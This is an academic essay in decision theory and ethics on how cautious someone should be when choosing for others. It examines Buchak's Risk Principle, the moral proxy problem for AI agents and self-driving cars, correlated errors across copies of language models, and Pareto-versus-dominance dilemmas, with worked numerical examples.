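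In the 2019 paper, Buchak gives another case, in which the driver of a carpool discovers that the back seatbelts do not work. She would need everyone's permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to ride without belts. Buchak admits that she does not know why this asymmetry exists, but thinks it fits how people choose for others and what they complain about. The case is weaker evidence than the injured shoulder, because an injury in a crash is so much worse than a delay that a risk-neutral driver might fix the belts too.

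Clatterbuck and colleagues object to this asymmetry, arguing that favouring caution already assumes strong risk aversion. In their example, a financial planner who is more cautious than the client lowers the client's chance of losing money but also the chance of a high return. Forgone income has the same kind of value as lost income, so the client has grounds for complaint. Courts compensate people more readily for actual losses than for missed gains, but scholars have also used risk aversion to explain that practice, so it may not be independent evidence for the asymmetry.

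Clatterbuck and colleagues also write that Buchak gives no justification for the asymmetry. That overlooks her 2017 argument about complaints, but the argument is still open to the charge of circularity. Buchak already accepts that missed gains justify some complaint, so the dispute is over how much weaker that complaint is than a complaint about a loss. She thinks it is weaker because the person making it has ended up better off. But giving extra weight to worse outcomes is what makes a risk attitude cautious. A risk-neutral person would find the helper's two answers equally good whenever the possible gain and loss were equal in size and likelihood.

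The charge also applies in the other direction, since anyone who counts a missed gain as being as bad as an equal loss has assumed risk neutrality. Neither side can prove its default without relying on an attitude to risk. Buchak can still appeal to the judgement that the second answer is irresponsible. Many people will share that judgement, but the appeal will not persuade those who don't. A better defence would give a reason for caution that does not depend on any attitude to risk.

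### Whether a duty not to harm helps

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to give them an equal benefit, even when nothing is uncertain. For example, taking a unit from a client seems worse than declining to give them one. Similarly, as Clatterbuck and colleagues explain, the legal duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which lawyers usually understand as injury or loss.

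A duty not to harm can explain both of Buchak's cases. Heat might make the acquaintance's pain worse, while ice at worst leaves it unchanged. The driver would expose her passengers to injury, which matters far more than making them late.

However, the duty not to harm supports something narrower than the Risk Principle. Suppose a client already owns one unit and an adviser can exchange it for an even chance of three. If the gamble fails, the adviser has made the client one unit worse off. Now suppose the client owns nothing and the adviser must choose either one unit or the same gamble as a gift for the client. The possible final amounts and their chances are the same as before, but a failed gamble leaves the client no worse off than at the start. The duty counts against gambling only in the first case, whereas the Risk Principle rules it out in both, because REU depends only on the final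 amounts and their chances.

So there is independent support for being careful with what people already have, but not for a cautious default in general. The duty to be careful also doesn't determine how careful to be. For example, everyone who drives exposes other people to some risk of injury, and most people accept that as reasonable.

### What counts as the loss

Being cautious about which risk attitude to assume need not lead to a cautious default, because the result depends on what the chooser counts as a loss. The best choice between the two tuberculosis tests also depends on how common the disease is, as well as on how bad each error is. One test has a higher rate of missed cases and the other a higher rate of false alarms, both by nine percentage points. If one patient in ten is sick, the test that misses fewer cases is better on average only if a missed case is more than nine times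 as bad as a false alarm.

The adviser from the earlier example faces a similar choice between one sure unit and an even chance of three, for a client who may be risk-neutral or may be cautious and square probabilities. Defaulting to the sure unit leaves a neutral client 0.5 worse off by their own valuation, while defaulting to the gamble leaves a cautious client 0.25 worse off. The gamble therefore gives the smaller average loss from mismatch unless more than two thirds of such clients are cautious.

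An adviser who wants to protect the client with the lowest valuation takes the sure unit, because the gamble might be worth only 0.75. An adviser who wants to minimize the largest possible mismatch takes the gamble, because it risks a mismatch of 0.25, while the sure unit risks 0.5. Both advisers are cautious, but they make opposite choices. Less extreme advisers, who apply m(p) = p² to either measure, fall in between.

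| What the adviser aims for | When she gambles |
|---|---|
| The highest possible minimum valuation | only if she is sure the client is neutral |
| The best valuation, with m(p) = p² | if the chance that the client is cautious is below 42 per cent |
| The smallest average mismatch | if that chance is below 67 per cent |
| The least mismatch, with m(p) = p² | if that chance is below 73 per cent |
| The smallest possible maximum mismatch | unless she is sure the client is cautious |

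An adviser who is risk-neutral at the meta-level reaches the same answer whether she considers valuations or mismatches. The two differ only by what a perfect match would have given the client, and the average of that amount is the same whatever she chooses. A cautious adviser has to decide whether to be cautious about valuations or about mismatches. Clatterbuck and colleagues are therefore right that a cautious default can rest on caution at the meta-level, but only if the adviser is cautious about valuations. Caution about mismatches makes her more willing to gamble than a neutral adviser.

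The common feeling that it is worse to treat a cautious client boldly than a bold client cautiously is right for some gambles and clients and wrong for others. If the prize were 2.5 units instead of three, a neutral client would lose 0.25 under the safe default and a cautious client would lose 0.375 under the risky default. The comparison also depends on which clients are possible. Someone at Buchak's limit values the original gamble at 0.5 and so would lose 0.5 by gambling, the same amount a neutral client loses under the safe default. A risk-seeking client with r(p) = √p values that gamble at 2.12 and would lose 1.12 if the adviser took the sure unit.

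All these figures assume that a unit matters equally to every client. If the cautious client is much poorer and each unit matters more than twice as much to that client, the mismatch of 0.25 is the worse one. An adviser who knows only how each client ranks gambles cannot tell whether a unit matters more to one client than to another.

The adviser would also have to know how common each attitude is. Holt and Laury's experiments do not settle this, because the share of risk-averse participants was below two thirds in some conditions and above it in others. Buchak considers whether the adviser should just assume a typical attitude. She replies that if facts about a person's group are good evidence of that person's own attitude, the Risk Principle already allows the adviser to use them. If they are not, the adviser must use the cautious default. Allowing such evidence makes the principle more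 flexible, but a bare majority of bold clients would still not be enough to justify the gamble, even though the gamble would then be the better choice on average here.

### Departing from an attitude one knows

The second half of the Risk Principle requires people to defer to a risk attitude they know. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma distinguishes this view from two others, that the chooser may use any rational attitude, including her own, and that she must use one particular attitude whoever she is choosing for. Thoma's example is a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 18. The gamble costs 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral doctor would choose it. A patient who squares probabilities would find it as bad as losing about 3.4 years for certain, so he would prefer to lose the two years. *Should doctors take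 more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, from Philosophy and Medicine, presents Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' risk attitudes as well as their preferences about outcomes.

Buchak has since given another reason for a cautious default: choosing for someone resembles distributing goods fairly among the people they might turn out to be. On this view, the version of them that fares worst has a special claim. Thoma objects that this reasoning would seem to justify caution even when the chooser knows the person is bold, which the Risk Principle forbids.

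In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens accepts something close to that result. On his view, a chooser may sometimes be more cautious than a reasonable, well-informed person would be. He discusses a study by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, who found that unscheduled caesareans are more common among mothers who are not doctors. In his simplified version, a vaginal birth has a two-thirds chance of an outcome worth 1 and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 0, while a caesarean is certain to be worth slightly less than two thirds. A fully informed mother would narrowly prefer the vaginal birth. An obstetrician who squared the probability on her behalf would value the vaginal birth at only 0.44 and would operate. Bovens suggests that obstetricians carry out the wishes of mothers who are doctors but decide for other mothers, and that they cannot bear a death under their care.

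The study is weak evidence for this explanation. Bovens notes that Buchak's principle could also explain the pattern, since an obstetrician may know less about the risk attitudes of mothers who are not doctors. He also reports that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that fees cause at least some of it. Even if this explanation of their behavior is wrong, Bovens could still be right about what obstetricians are permitted to do.

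Thoma raises two difficulties for that claim. If the obstetrician's distress counts as one of the bad outcomes, he is no longer choosing only on the mother's behalf. If, instead, he may choose the risk attitude himself, it is hard to see why he may be more cautious than she is but not bolder.

Whether a chooser should defer to another person's risk attitude at all may depend on whether risk attitudes are tastes or strategies. If a patient values safety in itself, ignoring that is like ignoring any other preference about how her life goes. Thoma finds the case for deference much less clear if the patient's attitude is only a strategy. A shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces has a kind of strategy, but someone who shops for him doesn't wrong him by taking the one on the right. A cautious person might also want a bolder agent, so an adviser who knows a client's own attitude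 may still not know which attitude the client wants the adviser to use.

### When every option is bad

The Risk Principle looks least attractive when the safe option guarantees a bad result. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take a risk for another person even if a safer option has higher expected utility. This is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. As Thoma summarizes the argument, the gamble must offer a chance of lifting the person above the threshold of a minimally decent life.

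Someone might need three units for a decent life and face a choice between one unit for sure and a 30 per cent chance of three. The gamble averages only 0.9 units, so a risk-neutral adviser or anyone following the Risk Principle would refuse it. Yet taking the sure unit guarantees a life that is not decent. Hecht raises the same kind of doubt about the principle in an abstract for the *Higher seminar in practical philosophy* in Stockholm. The principle is hard to accept when taking a risk is the only way to avoid a bad outcome.

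A decent life is arguably worth much more than three times as much as the life one unit buys. The gamble might then be better on average, and taking it would not require a taste for risk. But even if the chance of success rose to one half, an adviser at Buchak's limit would refuse unless the decent life were worth more than six times as much.

Hecht's case also challenges Buchak's argument that complaints about missed gains are weaker because the people who make them have ended up relatively well off. Here the safe choice leaves the person badly off, and the complaint is that nobody gave them a chance of anything better. Thoma reports that the philosopher Julian Jonker draws the opposite lesson from vulnerability, arguing that it makes caution more important when the chooser does not know the person's attitude. The two positions may fit different cases, since vulnerable people have the most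 reason to fear a gamble that could make things worse, but also the most reason to want one if they are already below the threshold and have little left to lose.

### What people do when they choose for others

Buchak appeals to common practice, but experiments do not show that people are generally more cautious for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. The results varied with the kind of decision and with whether the experimenters described it in terms of gains or losses. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed conflicting studies, some finding strong shifts towards risk and others finding no shift or a shift towards caution. Their meta-analysis found at most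 a very small average difference. They also found that people's predictions of what others would choose were "relatively unrelated" to the choices they made for them, so people do not seem to follow a strong norm of deference either.

These experiments do not test the Risk Principle directly, because they compare people's choices for others with their choices for themselves, not with those of the most cautious reasonable person. But if most people are much less cautious than that person, as Buchak believes, following the principle would require them to be much more cautious when choosing for strangers than for themselves. On average, participants showed little sign of this. The results do not show how people ought to choose, but they weaken an argument for the principle based on how people already choose.

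How people's caution for others varies with the kind of decision fits a duty not to harm better than a general rule of caution. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier studies in which people made riskier choices for others where risk-taking is valued. The study tested whether this reverses for physical safety, where caution is valued. In medicine, people accept less risk for others than for themselves. They are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else if it protects against a painful or deadly illness, and more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death. The injured shoulder and the broken seatbelts both involve physical safety, so they may make caution on behalf of others seem more widespread than it is.

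Fear of blame may explain some of the caution people show when choosing for others. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* reports two studies in which people took fewer risks with possible gains when they chose for someone else. The proposed explanation is that a sure gain lets the chooser take credit for a good result. The same reasoning predicts that people will gamble more readily for others to avoid a sure loss, because they do not want to be responsible for it. An adviser with these motives is protecting herself from blame, so her client has no particular reason to welcome either her caution or her boldness.

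## One setting for many users: repeated choices and shared errors

A developer who sets an AI agent's risk attitude sets it for every choice the agent's copies will make, whereas an adviser with one client makes one choice at a time. The developer could ask how cautiously the agent should act for a single user, or could add up the likely results for all users and choose the setting that does best overall. Thoma argued in 2022 that these two approaches can lead to opposite settings, even if everyone agrees how good and how likely each outcome is.

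### For whom the agent acts

Thoma treats self-driving cars, robot nurses and similar systems as moral proxies, which make decisions on behalf of humans and cannot bear moral responsibility themselves. The moral proxy problem is the question of which humans they act for. They might act for low-level agents, the people who would otherwise have faced each decision, such as a driver or a local rescue coordinator. Or they might act for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many of these systems at once. The answer determines whether to evaluate how one car should handle one emergency or how every car of that model should handle all emergencies of that kind.

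Sometimes the two views lead to the same setting. If drivers could adjust their cars' ethics, for example, each might pick a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer everyone to pick an altruistic one. Each driver would therefore have her own reasons to accept a common setting. Thoma's argument is about cases without this benefit, where one agent's choice affects neither the results of another agent's choice nor the probabilities of those results.

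### A hundred rescues and a hundred thousand lane changes

In the rescue case, a team can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Thoma imagines a designer who must make the same choice in 100 independent cases like this. Always choosing the sure rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at below 0.5 per cent. The chance is actually about 0.04 per cent, because at least 67 of the 100 rescues would have to fail. Thoma accepts caution in a single rescue but finds it unreasonable in someone deciding all 100.

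In the other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car carrying two people comes up behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths (0.002 rather than 0.003), but Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out killing two.

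Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying leads to 300 deaths on average and always changing leads to 200. Thoma puts the chance of more than 250 deaths from always changing at about 0.7 per cent, and a binomial calculation gives the same figure. Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths from always staying at below 0.1 per cent. It is nearer 0.14 per cent, but this does not affect the argument. If the results of the two policies are independent, the chance that always changing would kill more people than always staying is about one in 11,000.

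A more serious difficulty is that moderate caution does not lead anyone to stay in the lane. In an earlier talk, Thoma said that a person making this choice might just give extra weight to the worst outcomes, without looking only at the worst case. An agent who squares probabilities does this, but she finds staying as bad as losing 0.0060 lives for certain and changing as bad as losing only 0.0040, so she changes lanes. With a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, she would stay only if k were above about 480, while Buchak's limit on reasonable caution corresponds to a k of about 2.6. A risk function that falls steeply just below certainty could also make her stay, but someone with that attitude is reacting to tiny risks in particular. The rescue case is therefore better evidence that reasonable caution in single choices can conflict with the best policy for many.

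### What each answer costs

Thoma concludes that agents acting for users may need to be cautious in single choices, while agents acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in them. These preferences belong to different people, so nobody is being inconsistent. Samuelson's colleague, by contrast, held both preferences himself when he refused one bet but wanted a hundred. A cautious user also has no reason of her own to welcome the risk-neutral setting, which leaves her odds unchanged and only makes her agent take a gamble she would have refused.

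One argument for letting each user's risk attitude guide their agent appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that powerful institutions should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. If several risk attitudes are reasonable, letting people set their own is an obvious way to respect that. Another argument is that if the law blames users for what their agents do, it seems unfair to program those agents in a way that makes sense only as a policy for everyone. Thoma is less persuaded by the objection that a common setting would be paternalistic, because that objection assumes the choice belonged to the user.

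Siding with the user means accepting that the agents will almost certainly save fewer people in total and that regulators should not intervene. A developer who does not know users' attitudes and follows Buchak's Risk Principle would choose the most cautious reasonable setting for everyone, which makes the loss even larger.

In favour of the designer's side, Thoma points out that designers determine all these choices. To design for one user at a time, they would have to ignore consequences they know about. Luck also partly determines which cars meet an emergency, so it may be unfair to blame only the owners of those that do. Companies or regulators could take responsibility instead, and it would then be natural to judge the setting by its results across all the cars. But this would give companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and would leave users living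 with the results of choices they would never have made.

Dividing responsibility between designers and users does not avoid the problem, because before they could negotiate a setting, they would have to agree on whether they were deciding one case or all of them. Thoma suggests in a short article for a general audience that the right answer may vary with the context.

At least one developer already thinks about its system's choices in the aggregate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best overall response. Some tasks, it says, may still be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them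 to harm others. A risk-neutral developer could agree if the harm were large enough. But Anthropic also wants Claude to prefer the most cautious action available when it has reason to depart from what its users want, partly because Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations". Such errors violate the assumption in Thoma's argument for neutrality that the results of different choices are independent.

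### When copies fail together

Suppose that each of n choices has a result with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose also that any two results have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and of the n(n − 1) covariances between different results, each of which is ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

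σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ does not, so adding more choices eventually does little to make the average safer.

In the rescue case, the risky option saves 1.5 people on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 100 such rescues are independent, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.15, so the risky policy almost never does worse than the safe one. If the rescues have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the chance of doing worse is about 16 per cent by a normal approximation. With a million rescues, that chance would still be about 15 per cent.

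The normal approximation suits results that depend on many small shared influences, such as the weather or a slightly outdated map. A software flaw might instead make all the risky rescues succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single coin toss decides all of them, and that they are otherwise independent. The correlation is again 0.1, but the chance of doing worse than the safe policy is now only about 5 per cent. But in almost all of those cases, the teams save nobody.

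The table shows the effect of making this kind of shared failure more likely. The last column gives the value of 100 risky rescues to a designer who squares probabilities and considers all the rescues together. The safe policy is always worth 100.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent rescues | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Value to a cautious designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.04% | 142 |
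| 0.1 | 9.2 | 5% | 129 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 20% | 99 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 35% | 81 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75 |

This designer still prefers the risky policy until the correlation reaches about 0.39, so a small amount of shared failure does not undermine Thoma's conclusion. A risk-neutral designer prefers it at any correlation, because it still saves 150 people on average. But Thoma's argument was meant to persuade people who find caution reasonable, by pointing out that neutrality was almost certain to turn out better. If copies often fail together, that is no longer true, and a designer would need some other reason to be neutral.

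Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare, because its failures are correlated. Several studies have since measured the correlation between language models' errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 1,000 would be hardly better.

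Mixing models helped somewhat, since the correlation between different model families was about 0.40. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to preference optimisation, the training stage in which a model learns to favour responses people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Using models from several companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so among larger models and among models from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

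These figures probably overstate the problem for rescues and cars, because the models in the two betting and forecasting experiments all answered the same questions. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors in such a test, because if two of them gave an event a 60 per cent chance, their errors would be identical whether or not it happened. Trading agents that react to the same news are in a similar position, but cars in different cities meet different pedestrians. A car's designer needs to know how often copies fail together in *different* situations, and that correlation could be much lower than 0.7.

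### The attitude as a shared bet

Copies can also share an error when they face unrelated situations. Suppose the designer of the rescue system estimates the chance of success at 50 per cent, but the true figure is the same for every rescue and equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent. The risky policy then saves an average of either 0.9 or 2.1 people per rescue. Over 100 rescues, it does worse than the safe policy about 39 per cent of the time. Over a million, this rises to 50 per cent, because the results of a longer series are more likely to be close to the true figure.

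Choosing a risk attitude for everyone can be a shared bet of the same kind. Suppose a developer who is unsure whether to be risk-neutral or to average square roots sets a policy for 1,000 users, who each face the earlier choice between a sure 37 and an even chance of 100. The gambles are independent. If the cautious standard applies to each user separately, gambling is worth either 50 to every user or 25 to every user, depending on which standard is correct. Adding users doesn't reduce the developer's risk of adopting the wrong standard.

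If the cautious standard applies to the total instead, it values the 1,000 gambles at about 49,987, while the neutral standard values them at 50,000. Both values exceed the sure option's 37,000, so the developer should gamble whichever standard is correct. The developer may therefore have less need to settle how cautious to be than whether to apply that caution to each user's result or to the total.

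Uncertainty about users' own attitudes is different because it can average out. The adviser who squared probabilities at the meta-level took the sure unit for a single client of unknown attitude. If she had three or more such clients with independent attitudes, and cared about the sum of their valuations, she would gamble for all of them. Some clients would probably be neutral, and their higher valuations would make up for the lower valuations of the rest. So a developer with many users can be almost neutral about not knowing their attitudes and still face a large risk of being wrong about which attitude is correct.

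### Shared risks in evolution

Models of natural selection contain a similar contrast between shared and independent risks. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that evolution should make individuals more averse to shared risks than to independent ones. In *The origin of risk aversion* (2014), Zhang, Brennan and Lo show that selection favours risk aversion if everyone in a generation faces the same reproductive risk, but risk neutrality if each individual's risk is independent.

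Suppose cautious animals always leave one offspring, while bold ones have an even chance of leaving 3 or 0.3 on average. The bold animals leave 1.65 on average overall. If their luck is independent, a large population of them grows by about that factor every generation, reaching about 150 times its original size after ten. If they all have good or bad years together, a good year followed by a bad one multiplies the population by 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. After five good years and five bad ones, it has shrunk to about 59 per cent of its original size, while the cautious population has stayed the same. The average is still 1.65 offspring per generation, but it depends on a few very lucky runs.

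Shared risks can also favour variety. According to *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, members of a population facing shared shocks must behave differently from one another so that some survive, whereas individuals with independent risks can all safely behave alike. A developer who feared that one shared error could be ruinous would have a similar reason to vary the setting across copies.

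The parallel has limits. In simulations reported in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, the favoured attitude also depended on how each generation was drawn from the last, on life history and on the distribution of payoffs. More importantly, selection favours caution about shared risks because populations multiply, so one disastrous year reduces every later generation. The numbers of people saved in separate rescues add up, and a bad year does not reduce how many people the teams can save in the next. The evolutionary result therefore gives a risk-neutral developer a reason for caution only where losses compound, as they would if an early disaster ended the rescue programme. It also describes which attitudes spread, and an attitude can spread without being reasonable.

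### The person who loses

Even if the total is almost certain to be good, some people will do badly under a bold policy, and a developer may have to justify it to them. In the rescue case, the developer can appeal to each victim's chance of survival. Each choice involves four victims, one at one accident and three at the other. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 per cent chance of being saved under the safe policy and a 37.5 per cent chance under the risky one. No risk attitude favours a lower chance of survival when the only outcomes are living and dying. A victim thinking only of their own survival therefore has no reason to share the designer's caution about how many people each rescue saves.

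A victim who knows where she is may object to the risky policy. If she is alone at one accident, she would certainly survive under the safe policy but gets no help under the risky one. Her complaint is about the unfair distribution of risk, which Thoma deliberately sets aside. If harming either of two people would be equally bad, expected utility theory ranks harming one of them for certain the same as tossing a coin to decide which to harm, although the coin toss seems fairer.

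The total is a weaker justification when users can end up with more or less of something, such as savings. Suppose 100 people use an investment agent, and each can have either one unit for sure or a 50% chance of three units and otherwise nothing. If the agent always gambles, the total rises from 100 to about 150, but around half of the users get nothing. The developer can be nearly certain of a good total, but each user receives only the result of her own gamble. A user who squares probabilities values that gamble at 0.75, less than the sure unit, however many other people use the agent.

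The users could change this by agreeing to pool their results. If the gambles are independent, an equal share of the pool is worth about 1.42 to the cautious user, so she should prefer it to the sure unit. But if the gambles can fail together because of the kind of flaw described earlier, with a correlation of 0.7, her share is worth only about 0.81, and she should refuse. A user who makes many small, independent investments of her own does not need a pool. For a user who will use the agent for one large decision and cannot pool the result, the developer has to justify the gamble as a choice for her alone.

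## Users who disagree about risk

When users disagree about risk, a developer who gives each of them the prospects they prefer may be certain of a worse total. Suppose that an investment agent has two users. Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Bob is risk-seeking, with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². The developer can set up the service in two ways, and a coin toss affects what the users get:

| Set-up | Heads | Tails | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
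|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 3, Bob 10 (total 13) | Ann 3, Bob 0 (total 3) | 3 | 7.5 |
| B | Ann 10, Bob 7 (total 17) | Ann 0, Bob 7 (total 7) | 2.5 | 7 |

Both users prefer A, which gives Ann a sure amount and Bob a gamble. But B's total is four units higher however the coin lands. After heads, one user has 10 under either set-up, and the other has 3 under A but 7 under B. After tails, one user has nothing under either set-up, and the other again has 3 under A but 7 under B. B therefore also looks better to most people who care about more than totals.

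Two attractive principles conflict here. Ex ante Pareto forbids choosing an option if everyone affected prefers another before they know the outcome, so it rules out B. Statewise dominance forbids choosing an option if another has a better outcome in every possible state, so it rules out A. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl presented this conflict as a dilemma in 2020. Cibinel explains in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) that people who choose for others must sometimes, it seems, pick either an act that everyone likes less than some other act or one that is sure to turn out worse than some other act.

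The more the users disagree about risk, the more they can lose. An even chance of 10 units is worth 2.5 to Ann and 7.5 to Bob. If A gave Ann slightly more than 2.5 and B gave Bob slightly less than 7.5, both would still prefer A, at a certain loss of almost five units, the difference between their certainty equivalents. Two risk-neutral users would both value the gamble at 5 and prefer B, so no conflict would arise.

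Ann and Bob could avoid the dilemma if the units were money and they could trade. Under B, they could agree that Ann pays Bob five units after heads and Bob pays Ann five after tails. Ann would then have 5 for sure, and Bob would have 12 or 2, so both would do better than under A whether the coin landed heads or tails. The dilemma is therefore most serious for things people cannot transfer, such as health or time, and for services whose users have no way to make such a deal.

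### When a shared preference counts

Users may agree on an option only because they are misinformed. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) therefore restricts ex ante Pareto to cases where everyone affected has the same evidence and beliefs as the chooser, knows what is good for them and has a reasonable attitude to risk. An AI agent often has information that its users lack, so its developer may have good reason to overrule a preference that all the users share. This reason does not apply to Ann and Bob, who know exactly what A and B offer.

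Cibinel uses a simpler case to argue that respecting such preferences conflicts with welfarism, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on people's well-being. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 10 units and which gets nothing. Under the other, each person gets 5 for sure.

If both people are like Bob, they value the gamble at 7.5 and prefer it, so by ex ante Pareto it is the better policy. It can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than five units each, and since its two outcomes differ only in who wins, both must be better. If both people are like Ann, they value the gamble at 2.5, and by the same reasoning five units each is better than 10 for one person and nothing for the other. The amounts are the same in both cases, so the ranking of outcomes has to depend on something besides welfare.

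Welfarists can resist this argument by insisting that only one attitude to risks in welfare, such as neutrality, is reasonable. Otherwise, they have to give up ex ante Pareto. A developer who judges a setting only by how well off its users end up is in the same position, and will sometimes have to impose a policy that every user would reasonably have refused.

### Complaints, and what they are worth

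Cibinel (2022) tries to escape Blessenohl's dilemma by considering people's complaints. A natural way to apply this to Ann and Bob is to let people complain about a bad result only if they would have preferred the option that avoided it. Nobody can complain under A, because Bob wanted the gamble, even though it may leave him with nothing, and Ann wanted the sure 3, even though B might have given her 10. Under B, Bob can complain after heads, when he has three units fewer than the gamble he wanted would have given him, and Ann can complain after tails, when she has three fewer than the sure amount she wanted.

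If complaints make an outcome worse, A may no longer be certain to turn out worse. For that to be so, each unit of complaint must matter at least a third more than a unit of welfare, because a complaint of three units has to outweigh a gain of four in the total. The account needs a way to set that weight, and Cibinel grants that the account needs supplementing to become a full theory.

It also treats two outcomes as unequal when everyone is equally well off in both, because people may have a complaint in only one of them. If the outcome without complaints is better, it should still be better when everyone in it is very slightly worse off. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a general result of this kind in 2001. Cibinel's 2024 paper uses it to argue that theories distinguishing between such outcomes give too little weight to welfare.

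An extreme example is what Cibinel calls the Unanimity Rule. It ranks one act at least as high as another only if everyone likes it at least as much, and it ranks outcomes by the acts that led to them. So if everyone prefers a risky act and it leaves them all badly off, the rule still ranks that outcome above any outcome the rejected act could have produced. If people disagree about which act is better, the rule does not rank the acts.

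Cibinel proves that no theory can satisfy ex ante Pareto and his dominance principles while also treating outcomes with the same welfare levels as equally good and ignoring people's risk attitudes when nothing is uncertain. A theory can avoid the problem with complaints by giving up the last condition, as the Risk-Priority View does by counting people's welfare differently depending on their attitudes to risk. In Cibinel's example, a risk-neutral person and a cautious person will both have nothing unless a chooser gives one of them a sure benefit. On some versions of the view, it is better to give 10 units to the risk-neutral person, equally good to give 5 to either, and better to give 2 to the cautious person.

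This looks unfair, since neither person faces any risk. One could defend it by asking what people would agree to in advance. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally likely to have nothing each or 10 each, and the developer will have one more unit to give to one of them. One rule gives the unit to Ann if they have nothing and to Bob if they have 10. Ann values this rule at 3.25 and deciding by coin toss at 2.88, while Bob values the rule at 8.25 and the coin toss at 8.13, so both prefer the rule. But if they end up with nothing, the developer must tell Bob that he gets no help because of a gamble he would have accepted but never took.

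### The same conflict without disagreement

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that the conflict can remain even if all users share one attitude to risk. Nebel criticizes Buchak's argument that a just distribution is the one a cautious person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be. Such a person gives extra weight to the worse off. In Nebel's example, the worse off of two people gets a weight of three quarters and the better off gets one quarter, as squaring probabilities would give.

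Buchak does not explain how to extend this to policies with uncertain results. Nebel considers three ways to do it. The ex post method scores each possible distribution with these weights, then applies the risk function to the scores. The ex ante method calculates what each person's prospects are worth to them, then weights those values. The veiled method treats each combination of person and state as one possible result for someone who might be any of the people. In this table, Cat and Dan both square probabilities, and the two states are equally likely.

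| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post method ranks C above D, although both people prefer D. It penalises D because the quality of the distribution varies between states, even though this variation puts neither Cat nor Dan at greater risk of doing badly. The ex ante method ranks E above D, although D has the better distribution in both states. A developer using it would even turn down free information about which state was actual, because either answer would lead to choosing D. The veiled method ranks F above E, although both people prefer E. It also ranks F above C, although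 C has the better distribution in both states by Buchak's weights.

Trouble also arises with a simple total, which gives no extra weight to the worse off. Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make the usual Allais choices. One policy gives Afryea $1 million for sure and Beom-seok a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and gives Beom-seok an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first policy. But Mogensen arranges the lottery tickets so that, whichever ticket is drawn, the policies pay the same two sums and differ at most in who gets which. Each ticket therefore gives the same total under both policies.

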